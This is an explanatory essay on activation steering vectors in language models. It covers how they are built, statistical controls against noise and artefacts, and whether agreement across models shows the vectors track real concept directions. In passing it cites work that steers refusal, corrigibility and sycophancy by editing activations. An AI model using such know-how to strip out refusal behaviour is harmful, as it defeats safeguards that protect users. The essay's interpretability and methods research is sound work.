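# Replication across models as evidence that steering vectors are real concept directions

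## What is a steering vector, and what would make it real?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to push its output toward a concept such as honesty, joy or refusal. The technique needs no retraining. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that don't, records the model's internal state on both, and subtracts the average for the second group from the average for the first. The researcher then adds the result to the model's internal state while it writes something else. This often changes the writing in the intended way, and the same procedure often works in other models. Many researchers take this replication as a sign that models really represent the concept as a direction in their internal space. How well it supports that conclusion depends on what "really" means, since the word can refer to at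 least three claims that need different evidence.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At every layer it holds one list of numbers for that token, called the activation and written h. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, this list has 1,600 entries.

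Each layer computes something from the current activation and adds the result to it. The running total is the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's starting list plus the outputs of every block up to the layer in question. Since each layer adds to this total, a researcher can too, and every later layer will compute from the altered total. After the last layer, for each token in its vocabulary, the model multiplies the activation entry by entry with that token's stored list and sums the products. The sum is the token's logit, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

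An activation is also a point in space, and the difference between two activations is an arrow with a length and a direction. Researchers compare the directions of two arrows using cosine similarity. They multiply the arrows' lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

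### The recipe

The simplest steering vectors are made from two words. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference at one layer while the model continued a different prompt. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and a declaration of love when steered.

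A single pair carries a lot of accident with it, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour they wanted and the other for its opposite, so that most of what had nothing to do with the behaviour would cancel. In general form the recipe is

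v = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

and its application is

h' = h + a·v

where v is the mean-difference vector and a is the steering strength. A positive a pushes toward the concept and a negative a pushes away from it.

Suppose a toy model's activations have three dimensions. They are (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3) on two joyful texts, and (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) on two neutral ones. The averages are (3, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is the steering vector v = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Partway through a new sentence, the model's activation is h = (1, 2, 2). Its stored list for "wonderful" is (2, 0, 0) and its list for "terrible" is (−1, 2, 0), which gives logits of 2 and 3. If these were the only two options, "terrible" would have a probability of about 73%. Steering with a = 0.5 changes the activation to (2, 2.5, 3). This raises the logit of "wonderful" to 4 and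 leaves that of "terrible" at 3, so "wonderful" would now have a probability of about 73%.

Unlike in the toy example, researchers usually add the vector around the middle of a real model, and all the later layers process it before the model outputs logits, so the choice of layer matters a great deal. With a vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that the effect increased up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. Strength matters too. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their multipliers because larger ones degraded the text. A steering result is always specific to its operating point, the layer and strength at which someone measured it.

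The raw value of *a* also means little by itself, because activations can be vastly larger in one model than in another. Among texts of the same class, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so they scale each push to the size of the activation that receives it. In the toy example, the push has length 1.5 and the activation has length 3, so the steering strength relative to the activation is one half.

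### The hypothesis behind it

People were steering models before 2023. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier to nudge activations, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new search for each vector. In 2023, researchers found that subtracting one set of activations from another was enough. Two months after Turner and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made the idea part of a broader programme to read concepts such as honesty, emotion and power-seeking from a model's activations and to control them. It took patterns of activation, rather than single neurons, as the unit of study. Panickssery and colleagues followed that December with contrastive activation addition, the averaged version of the subtraction method.

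Steering has a mixed record as a way to control models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of techniques on two Gemma 2 models and found that prompting beat every form of steering, although the mean difference was among the best tools for detecting a concept. Much of the interest in steering vectors therefore lies in what they might reveal about what happens inside a model.

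Steering vectors might reveal the structure proposed by the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that more of a concept means a larger component along its direction. The intuition comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier models assigned to single words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea its modern form, describing features of the input as directions in activation space. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that this wording had combined two ideas, that each feature occupies a single dimension and that features combine by addition and grow by scaling. He thought the second mattered far more.

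Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, since several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is safer but hard to refute. A successful steering experiment supports it for one concept, in one model, at one layer, and Lee and colleagues stress that support in one model does not guarantee support in another. By their count, the number of papers using the phrase rose from 5 at the end of 2022 to 612 at the end of 2025, and a large share of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering, without testing it. This is a reason for some caution, because an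 experiment is evidence for the hypothesis only if it could have come out the other way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also casts some doubt on the scaling idea by training one vector that steers toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

### Three things "real" can mean

Suppose a joy vector makes a model write more joyfully. The modest claim is that the effect is **repeatable**, meaning that a vector rebuilt from fresh texts and tested on fresh prompts would increase joy again. Evidence against this would be a vector that changes direction when someone swaps half the texts, or an effect that scatters around zero from prompt to prompt. Panickssery and colleagues found one clear effect and one doubtful one in Llama 2 13B Chat. On questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the average probability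 of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered sycophancy. With 50 test questions per behaviour, that difference of 0.03 could easily be noise, which repeating the test would help to check.

The next claim is that the vector is **specific**, meaning that it changes joy and leaves other things roughly as they were. A repeatable effect doesn't establish this, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output every time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) builds specificity into its definition of a steering vector, which must change its own concept without changing others that can vary independently of it. A joy vector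 that raised politeness or exclamation marks just as much would be evidence against specificity, as would a random vector of equal size that had the same effect. The wedding vector did well on one such test, since it improved GPT-2-XL's predictions on sentences about weddings and left its predictions on other sentences about as good as before. Panickssery and colleagues checked their vectors against a general knowledge test, where the average probability of a correct answer started at 0.63 and mostly moved by a few hundredths. This suggests the vectors did little damage to the model, but it is much weaker evidence of specificity, because a vector could leave a model's knowledge of chemistry alone and still shift the tone, length and agreeableness of its answers.

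The most ambitious claim is that the model itself **uses** the direction, representing joy along it and relying on it to read or write joyful text when nobody intervenes. Steering alone can't establish this, because it only shows what happens when someone changes the activations from outside. The claim would be weaker if the component along the vector stayed flat while the model wrote joyful text without steering, or if removing that component left its joyful writing intact, though in the second case the model might hold the concept in more than one place. One result suggests that a concept may not have a single direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for steering with directions for reading a concept off activations, which researchers do with a simple classifier called a probe. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was closer to the plain mean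 difference than the best reading direction was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. If a model used one direction for everything involving truthfulness, we might expect the two to coincide, but a probe also has to correct for variation unrelated to the concept, which accounts for some of the gap.

### What gets repeated in another model

"Another model" can mean one from a different family, of a different size, or with different training. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their design, training data and methods, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. A family often includes a size ladder, a series of models that differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Llama 2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models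 and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to all three. Many models also come in both a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned or chat version, which has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation.

A base model and its chat version are a special case because the chat version starts from the base model's weights. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B, added them unchanged to the chat version, and still saw a clear effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. This doesn't work between models that were trained separately. Their vectors often have different lengths, such as 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL and 512 in Pythia-70m. Even when the lengths match, the entries in one model's vectors don't correspond to those in the other's.

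The toy model shows why if we add a second model, B, that is the same except for a quarter turn of its axes, so that every list (x, y, z) becomes (y, −x, z). The activation (1, 2, 2) is now (2, −1, 2), the list for "wonderful" is (0, −2, 0) and the list for "terrible" is (2, 1, 0). The logits are still 2 and 3, and B behaves exactly like the first model on every input. Running the recipe on B gives the joy vector (1, −2, 2), whose cosine similarity with the original (2, 1, 2) is only 0.44. Adding this vector to B at half strength gives logits of 4 and 3, as before. But adding the original vector to B at half strength lowers the logit for "wonderful" to 1 and raises the logit for "terrible" to 5.5.

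The same rotation is possible in real transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. *ARO* (2026) explains that if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is rotated to match, the model computes exactly the same function. Little in training favors one orientation over another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their random starting point and found that the rotations between them were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. When he copied mean-difference vectors for sentiment and two other contrasts from one model into the others, they changed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they had in the original model. The copied vectors clearly did not reproduce their original effect, though his measure captures only the size of the change, not whether sentiment moved in the right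 direction.

The axes are not wholly arbitrary. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single entries across 12 models from six families and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap appeared in all 12 pairs they compared, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to allow two vectors to be compared entry by entry. Cosine similarity does not solve this problem either. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that angles are meaningful only once someone has specified which changes of coordinates count as harmless, and nothing specifies that in advance for two separately trained models.

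Unless a researcher fits a map from one model's space to the other's, only the method and its effect replicate. The same subtraction on the same contrasting texts gives a new vector in each model, and each vector shifts behaviour the same way. Studies differ in how much of the method they keep the same. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and settled on layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one. Sadeghi and Becker chose their depth in advance, a little under halfway up, which meant layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Searching every layer and several strengths gives an effect many chances to turn up, so a replication is stronger evidence when the researchers chose the layer and strength in advance.

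## How is a steering effect told apart from noise within one model?

A joy vector that makes a model write more joyfully in one test may have worked partly by chance. The researcher built it from a limited number of example texts, and other examples would have given a different vector. The test covered a limited number of prompts, and steering affects some prompts more than others. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt gives different text on each run. The researcher may also have tried dozens of layers and strengths and reported the best result. Even if the effect isn't due to chance, it may not depend on the vector's direction.

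### How many examples a stable vector needs

The mean-difference vector is an average, so its error shrinks as the number of examples grows. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples stay fixed and the comparison examples vary, the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples. Using four times as many comparison examples therefore halves the typical error.

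What this does to the vector's direction depends on how much the individual pairs disagree. Suppose the difference within a single pair is typically R times as long as the average difference over unlimited pairs. A vector built from n independent pairs then has an expected cosine similarity with the unlimited-data vector of about

1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

If R is 2, ten pairs give 0.88. If R is 4, ten pairs give only 0.63, and it takes about a hundred to reach 0.93. These values of R are realistic, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found ratios near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

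Researchers estimate a steering vector's stability by splitting the data. They divide the pairs at random into two halves, build a vector from each half, and take the cosine similarity r between the two, usually averaging over many random splits. Each half-vector is noisier than the full one, so r underestimates the full vector's stability. A standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the cosine similarity between two vectors built from separate full-sized datasets. Its square root estimates the cosine similarity between the full vector and the noise-free one. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses this last step for brain recordings. If r is 0.8, the two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94.

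Braun's thesis measured stability in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 behaviours, each with its own set of two-choice questions. For each behaviour, he built a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each of several smaller sizes and compared their vectors with the reference. Most behaviours passed a cosine similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate stability, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same 36 behaviours, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied so much that the noise hid real differences between ways of writing the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99.

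An unstable vector can also hide an effect. *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a formality vector that did nothing to Mistral-7B at any strength. Repeated extractions from random subsets of the 69 pairs gave directions with cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so there was no stable vector to test, and the null result doesn't show that the model resists formality. A sentiment vector from the same model, extracted using the same fraction of the data, had a similarity of 0.95 and worked.

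### Variation between prompts and between outputs

Even a stable vector has uneven effects across prompts. Braun and colleagues measured, with and without steering, how much higher the logit was for the answer that matched a behaviour than for the answer that didn't. Steering increased this difference on average but reduced it on about a third of test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A demonstration on a handful of prompts can therefore make the same vector look effective, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on which prompts are chosen.

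Researchers usually compare the model's responses to each prompt with and without steering, then average the changes. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For example, Panickssery and colleagues found a drop of 0.03 in sycophancy over 50 questions. If the standard deviation of the changes were 0.15 (an illustrative figure), the standard error would be about 0.02, and noise could plausibly explain the drop.

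Sampling adds noise when the model writes freely. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes this noise by always taking the most probable token, and includes a run at zero steering strength to catch differences that come from the software. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) keeps the randomness but gives the steered and unsteered runs the same random seed. The first method leaves less noise but shows only one of the many texts the model might have written. Sampling several texts per prompt shows more of them, but texts from the same prompt are not independent tests, so the error estimate has to group them by prompt.

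### Would any vector have done the same?

The random-direction control is the simplest test of whether a steering vector's direction matters. The researcher draws each entry of a new vector from a normal distribution, rescales the vector to the steering vector's length, and adds it to the activations at the same layer on the same prompts. This random vector is almost certain to be unrelated to the steering vector, because the cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

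One random vector is too weak a comparison, so the researcher draws many and ranks the real vector among them. Suppose a joy vector raises a joy score by 1.2 points, averaged over 100 prompts, and 200 random vectors give average changes scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the real vector were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The p-value is then 1/201, or about 0.005, when no random vector has a larger effect, and 5/201, or about 0.025, when four do. With only 20 random vectors, the p-value could never fall below 1/21, or 0.048. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested against three kinds of comparison vector at a threshold of 0.01. With 100 draws of each, the lowest p-value they could reach after correction was about 0.03, so they increased the number to 320 draws of each.

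To test whether an effect is specific to a steering vector, it has to be ranked against the effects of other vectors. Significance over prompts only supports the claim that the effect is repeatable, and random vectors can reach it too. *GEMS* (2026) tested random vectors in 18 conditions with 50 trials each. The share of trials in which the probability of the target words rose ranged from 10% to 76%, and 4 of the 18 results were statistically significant, where chance alone would give about one. A random vector has its own fixed effect, which a test over enough prompts will detect.

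In other tests, random vectors have very little effect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report where in a text someone has altered their activations. With 600 random directions per model, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model named the right place 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of the time, far less often than with concept vectors of the same size.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) ran a similar control on refusal. Their method rotates activations within a plane, usually built from refusal directions. When they used two random directions instead, five of six models showed little or no change in refusal. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, changed erratically and often wrote incoherent text. With one refusal direction and one random one, the method controlled refusal less well in most of the models. These results support the claim that the direction matters,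 but rotating in the fully random plane probably also changed the activations much less. A rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane, and in 4,096 dimensions a random plane holds about 2% of an activation's length.

### Why random vectors can be too easy to beat

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the later layers respond to variation of that kind. An isotropic random vector, one that favours no direction, mostly misses these directions. If eight directions out of 4,096 carry most of the variation, a random vector has on average 0.2% of its squared length there. A steering vector may therefore have a larger effect than such random vectors only because it lies where activations normally vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that earlier researchers who used isotropic baselines had already worried about this, and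 it builds random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) has a simpler alternative. It subtracts the activations of two randomly paired texts, which gives a vector that is like a steering vector except that it has no chosen meaning.

Shuffled-label vectors are a control made from the researcher's own data. For each pair of texts, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the "with concept" and "without concept" labels, then averages the differences and rescales the result. The texts and method stay the same, but the labels no longer consistently match the concept. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), vectors matched to the activations' pattern of variation test whether any typical direction would have the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would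 produce it.

Luo and colleagues built a real vector from 128 pairs to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with three other kinds of vector. They adjusted each vector's strength until all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vector then moved the score by 4.23.

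| Comparison vectors | Standard deviation of cosine similarity with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector looks far ahead of the isotropic vectors but only just ahead of the others. The 0.34 in the second row explains much of this difference, since it is close to the 1/√8 (about 0.35) expected if the real vector lay entirely within those eight directions.

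The shuffled vectors came closest because many of them were partial copies of the real one. If 70 of the 128 pairs keep their labels and 58 swap, the surplus of 12 still points along the original vector. The unrelated parts of the differences mostly cancel too, so when the researcher rescales what remains, the original direction can make up a large share of it. More pairs don't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. The p-value of 5/321 (0.016) missed the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, and they still counted the result as a failure. But it is weak evidence against the real vector, because the four that beat it were near-copies, and they sensibly recommend publishing the cosine similarities next to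 the p-value. A second failure is harder to dismiss. On the questions where steering worked worst, the real vector did no better than any of the three comparison groups.

### Other concepts and the reversed sign

Random and shuffled vectors have no intended meaning, so they can't show whether a joy vector differs from, say, a politeness vector. To test that, the researcher adds vectors for other concepts at the same size and measures joy, then adds the joy vector and measures the other concepts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, include this in their definition of success. A Paris vector must raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. Comparing the angles between vectors is not enough, because when Raj (2026) steered one behaviour and measured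 another in *How Far Can You Steer?*, the cosine similarity between the two behaviours' vectors predicted the side effect only modestly.

The easiest control is to reverse the sign. If adding a vector increases joy, subtracting it should reduce joy, whereas a vector that works by damaging the text will tend to do similar damage both ways. The sycophancy vector passed this test in Luo and colleagues' experiment, raising the score by 4.23 when added and lowering it by 3.90 when subtracted. But the test does little to rule out other explanations, because the effect of any small push is roughly proportional to its strength, so a random vector's effect will usually reverse too.

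### The best of many settings

Researchers have good reason to test several steering strengths. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall as steering gets stronger. Their tests on eleven language models supported the theory. The best layer and strength also differ between model sizes, so researchers can't safely copy a setting from another model instead of searching for one.

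Searching over many settings can make noise look like an effect. Suppose a vector does nothing and a researcher tests it at 32 layers and 7 strengths, for a total of 224 settings. If the results are independent noise from a normal distribution, the best will on average be about 2.8 standard deviations above zero. A single test would give a result that high by chance only about once in 400 times, but it is about what to expect from the best of 224.

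Errors in real settings are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and neighbouring strengths apply nearly the same push. If the 224 settings were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the expected best result from noise would be about 1.9 standard deviations, and with 10 it would be about 1.5. The equivalent number is hard to know, but the researcher can avoid estimating it by running the whole search on shuffled-label vectors, with the same shuffle at every layer, and keeping the best result from each search. Comparing the real vector's best result with these results accounts for both the number of settings searched and the correlation between them.

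The other solution is to test on held-out prompts, which were not used to build the vector or choose the setting. Raj divided the questions for seven behaviours into three parts. For sycophancy, 900 were used to build the vector, 300 to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for a final test in which nothing could be changed. Across four models, the effects of the chosen settings during selection and in the final test had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the behaviours that steered well in selection also steered well on new questions. However, a rank correlation would not show whether every effect had shrunk by the same proportion, and side effects held up less well. Raj first picked settings that appeared to lower scores by no more than 1 percentage point on any of three general ability tests, allowing for statistical error. Only 37.5% of these settings kept their effect and stayed within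 that limit on new data, compared with 72.7% when the limit was 3 points.

Selection inflates an apparent effect more when there are more candidates. Wu and colleagues searched for single neurons that each responded to one concept. In one representative model, the chosen neurons separated their concept from others by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to find them, but by only about 2 on new data.

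### Which vectors turn out to be reliable

Braun's two studies also looked for signs in the training examples that a vector would work. They measured directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector, and how many standard deviations separate the examples with and without the behaviour along the vector. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures predicted larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The share of questions that moved the wrong way was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six most steerable behaviours and about half for the six least steerable.

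Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) appears to contradict this. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship in their data but not a modest one.

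The two teams measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw size of the difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the spread. Raw size is a poor guide because random errors in a small sample make the vector longer, and averaging over more examples removes that extra length. In their experiments, the raw difference shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. They also scored how strongly the steered text showed a trait, without subtracting how strongly the trait appeared before steering. Their result is a good reason to ignore a vector's length, but it hardly tests Braun's predictors. Braun's predictors are also limited, since they come from one model answering two-choice questions.

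### A stable vector can measure the wrong thing

Braun and colleagues built seven vectors for each behaviour from the same 250 examples, using a different kind of prompt for each vector. The prompts included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these. All seven kinds of vector had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best, but their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. With 250 examples, sampling noise can't account for differences that large. Each kind of prompt gave its own stable direction, and if the behaviour has only one direction, at most one of the seven can be it.

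A very stable vector may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than the concept. In Braun's thesis, vectors computed from only ten pairs of prompts with an instruction and no answer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. This is probably because every positive prompt began with the same instruction and every negative prompt with its opposite, so the difference in wording was the same in every pair. These vectors steered no better than the others.

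*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a case that the random-direction control misses. With the answers in their original format, steering vectors had an average effect of 4.94 on a scale standardised against random vectors of equal length. When the researchers reversed how the answers were encoded, the average effect was zero, though it was close to 5 again in two other formats. Part of a vector's effect can come from the answer format, as with the bias toward particular answer letters that Tan and colleagues reported in 2024. Splitting the examples in half won't reveal this, because both halves use the same format, and collecting more examples in that format only makes the vector more stable.

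## Why does agreement between models count as evidence?

A joy vector that works in one model may owe its effect to accidents of that model, such as its random starting weights. A second model doesn't share those accidents. If a researcher predicts that a vector made the same way will increase joy in the second model, and it does, then either both results were luck or something the models share produced the effect. Each further success makes luck less plausible. The shared cause may be the concept of joy, but it could also be something else the models have in common.

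### Three explanations and five successes

Bayes' theorem makes the argument precise. Suppose a researcher considers three explanations before running any tests. The first, with probability 0.5, is that the vector follows a real direction, one that the models use to represent joy. The second, with probability 0.1, is that it works through a shared artefact, a cause other than joy that produces the same result in every model, such as a quirk in the wording of the example texts. The third, with probability 0.4, is that the vector does nothing and any success is noise. In any one model, the vector would pass the test with probability 0.9 under either of the first two explanations and 0.05 under the third. All these numbers are illustrative.

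After a success, the researcher multiplies each explanation's probability by its pass rate, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. After the first success, the products are 0.45, 0.09 and 0.02, which add up to 0.56, so the probability of a real direction is now 0.45/0.56, or about 80%.

| Models passed | Real direction | Shared artefact | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
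| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | less than 0.0001% |

Each success multiplies the odds of a real direction against noise by 18, and each failure divides them by 9.5. Even three successes in five models would leave a real direction about 80 times as probable as noise. The odds of a real direction against a shared artefact stay at whatever value the researcher starts with, here 5 to 1, no matter how many models are tested, because both explanations predict the same results.

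Only a test that a real direction and the artefact have different chances of passing can change those odds. If a real direction would pass with probability 0.9 and the artefact with probability 0.3, one success raises the odds from 5:1 to 15:1, which no number of plain repeats could do. Changing the answer format is one such test, since a vector that only captured the old format would probably fail. Using more varied models can also help if the suspected artefact comes from something that only some of them share, such as one developer's training data.

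The 5% pass rate for noise also assumes one attempt per model. If the researcher tries the equivalent of 20 independent settings in each model and counts a success if any of them passes, noise passes in a given model 64% of the time and in all five models 11% of the time.

### When the models are not independent

This multiplication is valid only if, under any one explanation, success in one model doesn't change the probability of success in another. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call a version of this condition conditional probabilistic independence and require it to hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

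If the direction isn't real, each success makes the next one less surprising. After one success, a shared artefact is already much more probable than noise, and an artefact would be expected to produce further successes. A researcher can miss this by lumping the artefact and noise together as "not real", with a combined probability of 0.5. This combined explanation predicts a pass in 22% of models on average, so the first success multiplies the odds of a real direction by 0.9/0.22, or about 4.1. Applying the same factor to all five successes gives odds of more than 1,100 to 1, when the correct figure is 5 to 1.

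Dependence can also be partial. Suppose a researcher measures the steering effect in n models, the errors all have the same variance s², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The average effect then has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average over m independent models would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

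m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Wu and colleagues found a positive steering effect in all 17 models they tested, which came from five families. If the correlation between models, r, were 0.5, those 17 models would count as about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more models would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If r were 0.1, the 17 models would count as about 6.5. Both values of r are only illustrations, but some correlation is likely because models share data and design.

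The mix of families matters as well. Seven of the 17 models were Qwen models. If the models within each family were identical, a plain average over all 17 would provide only as much evidence as 3.8 independent models, even if the five families were fully independent, because Qwen would dominate the average. Averaging within each family first would raise this to five.

The formula applies to averages, so it carries over only roughly to counts of passes and failures. Still, in the worked example, about two independent successes are enough to make noise very improbable. Correlation between models is a much bigger problem when the number of models is used as evidence against a shared artefact, because such an artefact would itself make their errors correlate.

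### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods agree on it, and treats robustness as a criterion of reality. We trust that a table has edges because sight and touch find them in roughly the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p to the power m, the same calculation we used above to rule out noise. Wimsatt's procedure also calls for finding the conditions under which the methods agree and explaining any failures. For steering, this means that a model in which the joy vector doesn't work is worth investigating, rather than just lowering the average.

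Replication across models differs from Wimsatt's table, however, because sight and touch are two methods applied to one object, while replication usually applies one method to many objects. It can show that many models respond to the method in the same way, but it does little to show that the method measures what its name suggests. Wimsatt draws on the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who wanted different methods to agree about the same trait, and also wanted evidence that the agreement didn't come from the method itself. The equivalent for steering would be to build joy vectors in several ways within one model and see whether they agree with one another more than with vectors for, say, politeness. The results so far are not very encouraging, since Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of prompt could give very different vectors for the same behaviour.

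Wimsatt also describes a case in which agreement between models was misleading. By the 1970s, a dozen mathematical models had suggested that group selection, meaning natural selection between groups rather than between individuals, was rarely important in evolution. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments on flour beetles. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that were common among them, all of which counted against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, even though the modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection. Agreement between language models from several developers can be just as misleading if every model receives the same example texts and the same judge scores all the outputs.

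Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised this worry as an objection to Richard Levins, the biologist from whom Wimsatt took the idea of robustness. Levins had argued that a result is more trustworthy when several simplified mathematical models lead to it. Orzack and Sober objected that the models might agree because of something they have in common rather than something about the world, and that comparing models with one another is not a way of observing anything. The second objection doesn't apply to steering studies, since each replication is an experiment on a real system, but the first applies fully.

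Stegenga and Menon show that experiments can fail in this way too. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it in several species, under both light and electron microscopes, and biochemists purified it and looked for its function. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of sample preparation. The two kinds of microscope rely on very different physics, but that didn't help because the error was already in the samples. The extraction recipe plays a similar role to sample preparation in steering research, since researchers use it to produce every model's vector.

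A conclusion can be correct even if all the evidence for it depends on one shared step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six lines of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. Critics reasonably pointed out that all six depended on the same purification step, which might have left some protein behind. The conclusion was correct, but the shared step made the combined evidence weaker than six independent lines would have been.

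### Is a direction real if researchers can push with it?

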